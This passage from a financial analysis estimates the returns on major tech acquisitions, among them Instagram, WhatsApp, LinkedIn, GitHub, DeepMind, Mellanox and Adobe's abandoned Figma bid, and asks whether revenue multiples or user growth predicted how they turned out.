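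Yahoo warned Broadcast.com's shareholders in the merger document that GeoCities' business model was unproven and that the business would suffer if many members disliked its commercialisation. Within weeks of buying GeoCities, Yahoo introduced terms of service that appeared to give it broad rights over members' pages, then backed down when members revolted. Free home pages were easy to find elsewhere, and blogs and social networks later replaced them. Yahoo divided Broadcast.com's services among its other products and then dropped them. It did not write down goodwill after either failure because it had used a method of merger accounting, since abolished, that recorded none.

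Tumblr, a blogging network popular with teenagers, was the cheapest of the eight per user, at about $4 for each monthly visitor. Yahoo paid mostly in cash. It never earned much from advertising on Tumblr, and wrote off $712 million of Tumblr's goodwill and other assets in 2015 and 2016. Verizon bought Yahoo's internet business in 2017 and banned adult content from Tumblr the next year, and traffic fell sharply. In 2019 Verizon sold Tumblr to Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com.

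### YouTube and LinkedIn

Google had its own video site when it bought YouTube, but users preferred YouTube. The purchase looked risky. The media company Viacom sued Google for $1 billion over copyright in 2007, in a case that lasted seven years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that YouTube was still about breaking even on revenue of roughly $4 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, later reported that YouTube's revenue from advertising and subscriptions passed $60 billion in 2025. The purchase price equals about ten days of that revenue, though Google also spent heavily on servers and payments to video makers, and absorbed years of losses.

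The best-documented bidding contest was for LinkedIn. Its merger filing shows that Microsoft raised its offer from $160 to $196 a share as a rival, identified in the press as Salesforce, kept bidding. The increase added about $4.8 billion to the price. LinkedIn's revenue grew by about 21% a year, and at only 4 times revenue the business would have been worth $71 billion in mid-2025, a return of about 12% a year since the purchase closed. A buyer can therefore pay a scarcity premium and still make money if growth lasts long enough.

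### WhatsApp

Facebook paid $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging app with $10.2 million in revenue and 450 million monthly users. WhatsApp now has more than 3 billion users, but *Meta Wins FTC Fight, Keeps Instagram Growth Machine Intact*, a short market summary, puts its revenue at only about $2 billion a year. At 10 times revenue, it would be worth $20 billion, about what Facebook paid eleven years earlier. For Facebook to have earned 12% a year on the purchase, WhatsApp would have to be worth $66 billion.

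The WhatsApp purchase could be judged more favourably on two grounds. Businesses buy adverts on Facebook and Instagram that open a WhatsApp chat, and Meta (Facebook's name since 2021) counts that money as advertising revenue rather than WhatsApp revenue. The market summary also cites a Wolfe Research estimate that WhatsApp's potential market is $30 billion to $40 billion. Winning about a fifth of it would justify the price at 10 times revenue.

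The other possible benefit to a buyer is avoiding losses to a future competitor. The US Federal Trade Commission argued in court that Facebook bought WhatsApp because it feared WhatsApp would build a social network. The court ruled for Meta in November 2025 without deciding the point. If the FTC was right, the purchase may have been worth far more than $19 billion to Facebook, but this would be hard to prove because the competitor never appeared.

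### Instagram's annual return

Instagram, a photo-sharing app, had no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it in April 2012. Investors had valued it at about $500 million days before. TechSpot reports the commonly cited price of $1 billion. Facebook paid partly in shares, which fell in value before the deal closed, so the final cost was closer to $700 million. The calculation below uses the full $1 billion.

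1. Documents from the antitrust case put Instagram's advertising revenue at $32.4 billion in 2021.
2. At the end of 2021 Meta's shares were worth about $922 billion. Subtracting $48 billion of cash and securities gives an enterprise value of $874 billion, or 7.4 times its 2021 revenue of $117.9 billion.
3. At the same multiple, Instagram was worth 32.4 × 7.4 = $240 billion.
4. The purchase closed in September 2012, 9.3 years earlier. If Instagram's whole value counts as a result of the deal, the annual return is (240/1)^(1/9.3) − 1, or 80%.

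Crediting all $240 billion to the purchase overstates the return. Facebook supplied the advertising system, the servers and much of the staff, and some people who moved to Instagram would otherwise have seen the same adverts on Facebook. The table shows the return if only part of the value is credited to the purchase.

| Share of Instagram's value credited to the purchase | Value credited | Annual return |
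|---|---|---|
| 100% | $240 billion | 80% |
| 50% | $120 billion | 67% |
| 25% | $60 billion | 55% |
| 7% | $17 billion | 35% |
| 1% | $2.4 billion | 10% |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in the antitrust case *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) suggests how low the share could go. When Facebook bought Instagram, it was an app for editing photos and sharing them with followers. By January 2025, Americans spent only 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts and most of it watching Reels, short videos that software mostly picks from strangers' accounts. Meta added Reels after TikTok had made the format popular. If only friends' posts count as what Facebook bought, the share is about 7% of today's Instagram, which is too low because Reels started with an audience that Instagram had already gathered.

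Even a 7% share of the value gives a return of 35% a year. Facebook's own shares gained 36% a year over the same period, so on the strictest view Facebook would have done about as well by buying back its shares. A return of 12% a year requires only 1.2% of the value. Instagram was a good purchase on almost any assumption, but the size of the gain depends on a judgment about its share of the value.

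The result also depends on the valuation date. Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, which cut its multiple to about 2.4. Applying that multiple to Instagram's 2021 revenue values it at $78 billion and lowers the return with full credit from 80% to 53%. The calculation leaves out the profits Instagram earned along the way and the money Facebook spent developing it.

### GitHub's closer result

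How much of the gain to credit to the acquisition matters more when the return is modest. Microsoft said in July 2024 that GitHub's annualised revenue had reached $2 billion. GitHub would have been worth $20 billion at 10 times revenue, a return of about 19% a year on the $7.5 billion Microsoft paid in 2018. US shares returned about 15% a year over the same period, including dividends.

Much of GitHub's recent growth came from Copilot, an AI coding assistant launched in 2021. Microsoft said Copilot had become a bigger business than all of GitHub had been at the time of the purchase. It built Copilot with its partner OpenAI, on models trained partly on public code. If Copilot made up a fifth of revenue and none of its value is attributed to the purchase, the return falls to 14%, slightly below the market's. If only half of GitHub's value is attributed to the purchase, the return is 5%.

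Microsoft also paid in shares, which rose about fourfold and were worth about $29 billion by July 2024, more than this estimate of GitHub's value. On these figures, GitHub's owners who kept those shares gained more than Microsoft did from owning GitHub, the opposite of what happened at GeoCities.

### AI and computing deals outside the rule

None of the following five purchases meets the rule, because none of the companies had many users. The buyers wanted the companies' researchers, chips or software.

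| Company, buyer and year | Reported price | Bought for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Google, 2014 | About £400 million | AI researchers |
| Nervana, Intel, 2016 | $350–400 million | Design for an AI chip |
| Mellanox, Nvidia, agreed in 2019 | $6.9 billion | Equipment that links computers in data centres |
| Habana Labs, Intel, 2019 | About $2 billion | AI chips |
| MosaicML, Databricks, 2023 | $1.3 billion | Software and staff for training AI models |

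DeepMind had no product when Google bought it. It reported a loss of £477 million in 2019 alone, and that year Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts, so running the laboratory soon cost more than buying it. Two of its scientists won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and the combined laboratory develops the Gemini models. The purchase was probably one of Google's best, but nobody can calculate the return, because DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies and Google might have built a similar laboratory by hiring.

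Intel bought two AI chip companies and got little from either. It launched Nervana's chips in November 2019, bought Habana a month later, and then stopped developing Nervana's main chip. Habana's Gaudi chips reached the market, but Intel missed its modest 2024 Gaudi sales target of $500 million. In January 2025 it decided not to sell the planned successor.

Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox had the lowest multiple of the group, about 6.3 times 2018 revenue of $1.1 billion. Nvidia reported networking revenue of $13.0 billion for the year to January 2025 and more than $31 billion for the following year, over four times the purchase price. Part of that revenue comes from NVLink, a connection between chips that Nvidia developed before the deal, so here too it is unclear how much to credit to the acquisition. Mellanox's technology mattered because AI developers began training models on thousands of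 chips at once, and the connections between chips limit how fast they can work together.

Intel reportedly bid about $6 billion for Mellanox and lost. Three months later it bought Barefoot Networks, which made chips for network switches, and in 2023 it stopped developing those chips. This fits the idea that Mellanox was scarce, since Intel settled for an alternative that proved less valuable. But it is only one case, and Intel had other problems.

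MosaicML's sale is the most similar of the five to today's deals. Its annualised revenue was reportedly about $20 million, so Databricks paid about 65 times revenue, or roughly $20 million for each of some 60 employees. Investors had last valued MosaicML at $222 million. Databricks released a model built with the team's methods in 2024, and in September 2025 it said its AI products had passed $1 billion of annualised revenue, though it doesn't publish how much of that comes from MosaicML's software. Naveen Rao, who co-founded both MosaicML and Nervana, left that month to start another company. Databricks paid mostly in its own shares, and its valuation rose from $38 billion before the deal to $134 billion in late 2025, so the sellers did very well.

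### Adobe's abandoned bid for Figma

All these estimates share a weakness, which is that nobody can observe what an acquired company would have been worth on its own. Figma is a rare exception. In September 2022 Adobe, which makes Photoshop, agreed to pay about $20 billion for Figma, whose software lets designers work together in a web browser. Figma expected $400 million of ARR by the end of that year, so the price was 50 times that figure. Adobe's shares fell 17% on the announcement, which cut its market value by about $29 billion, more than the price of Figma.

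Adobe and Figma abandoned their merger in December 2023 after British and European competition authorities objected, and Adobe paid a $1 billion termination fee. Figma listed its shares in July 2025 at a value of $19.3 billion, including staff share awards, according to Axios' *Figma raises $1.2 billion, creating new playbook for summer IPO* (2025). Renaissance Capital, which researches new listings, puts the listing value at $19.8 billion and the value after the first day of trading at nearly $70 billion.

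| Date | Value of Figma | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022, Adobe's offer | $20 billion | 50 (expected year-end ARR) |
| July 2025, listing price | $19.8 billion | 24 (last twelve months) |
| July 2025, end of first day | Nearly $70 billion | 85 (last twelve months) |
| February 2026 | $12 billion | 11 (calendar 2025) |
| 28 November 2026 | About $9 billion | 6 (forecast for 2026) |

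The February figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the November figure is an estimate. *Figma Inc (FIG)* (2026), a market data page, gives a value of $10.08 billion at $18.81 a share, which implies 536 million shares. Jadeja (2026), in *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI*, gives a later price of $17.22. With 536 million shares, that makes the company worth $9.2 billion, or about $10 billion if unvested staff awards are included. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026) gives a lower value, $8.5 billion, at a higher share price, so it must use a lower share count. By any of these estimates, Figma is worth about half of Adobe's bid or less.

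Figma's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $391 million, or $1.57 billion at an annual rate, which is 3.9 times the ARR it expected at the end of 2022. That is growth of about 45% a year, almost the rate Hugging Face would have to sustain for ten years to justify Nvidia's price. But Figma's multiple fell from 50 to about 6, which outweighed the growth. Figma would need annual revenue of about $5.5 billion for Adobe to have earned 12% a year at the present multiple.

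Some of the fall reflects the wider market. Fortune reported that software companies lost more than $285 billion in market value in February 2026 alone, and according to Jadeja, Adobe's shares trade at only 8 times expected earnings. Figma's gross margin, excluding items such as share-based pay, also fell from 86% to 82% in a year. Jadeja thinks investors underestimate how fast customers are buying Figma's AI features, and sets a price target of $27.86. Even that price would value Figma at about $15 billion.

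The market value of an independent Figma does not include what Adobe would have gained from the combination, such as selling Figma to its own customers or removing a competitor, so Adobe might reasonably have paid more than that value. Figma might also have grown faster or slower under Adobe. Whether the bid looks too high also depends heavily on the date. On the evening of 31 July 2025, Figma was worth more than three times Adobe's bid and Adobe seemed to have missed a bargain, but sixteen months later it seemed lucky not to have bought the company.

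### What separated good outcomes from bad

Revenue multiples did not predict how the eight platforms turned out. Six of them probably cost more than 50 times revenue, counting Instagram, which had none, and YouTube, whose revenue Google called immaterial. Three of the six lost nearly all their value, two became enormously valuable, and WhatsApp's result is still in doubt. The two bought at lower multiples, LinkedIn and GitHub, did respectably. High multiples were associated more with widely varying results than with poor ones. In 2021, Instagram alone was worth more than the $67 billion that buyers paid for all eight.

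Price per user was no better at predicting how the companies fared. The later user counts in the table below are the latest public figures, and companies define a user differently.

| Company | Price per user | Later users, as a multiple of users at purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast.com | $7,100 per daily visitor | Closed |
| GeoCities | $1,300 per member site | Closed |
| GitHub | $268 | 6 |
| LinkedIn | $61 | 3 |
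| WhatsApp | $42 | 7 |
| Instagram | $33 | 100 |
| YouTube | About $23 | Nearly 30 |
| Tumblr | $4 | Lost most of its audience |

User growth after the purchase perfectly separates the five survivors from the three failures, but a buyer can't observe it in advance, and all eight platforms had grown quickly before they were sold. With so few cases, a perfect match can also be luck. There are 56 ways to pick five companies out of eight, so a random factor that splits them five to three has a one-in-56 chance of picking exactly the survivors. Someone who tried 20 such factors would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one that fitted.

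The buyer's ability to earn from users also seems to matter. Facebook could show its existing advertisers' adverts on Instagram, and Google could do the same on YouTube. WhatsApp had the same owner as Instagram and more users at purchase, but private messages leave little room for adverts. Yahoo also sold advertising, but failed with all three of its platforms. Since Yahoo made all the failed purchases, the eight cases can't show whether it was a bad owner or chose bad companies.

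Outside conditions affected both prices and results. Yahoo made two of its purchases a year before the dot-com crash. Instagram benefited from the spread of smartphones, which 35% of Americans owned in 2011 and 91% in 2024, according to the court's opinion. Figma grew very quickly but still lost half its value when investors turned against software companies.

Successful buyers had often tried and failed to build an alternative. Google's own video site lost to YouTube, and Microsoft closed CodePlex, its rival to GitHub, shortly before it bought GitHub. A buyer can know about such a failure before it bids, and the failure is fairly direct evidence that the target would be hard to replace. GeoCities, by contrast, had close competitors such as Tripod and Angelfire, and a member who disliked Yahoo's terms could open a free page on either the same day.
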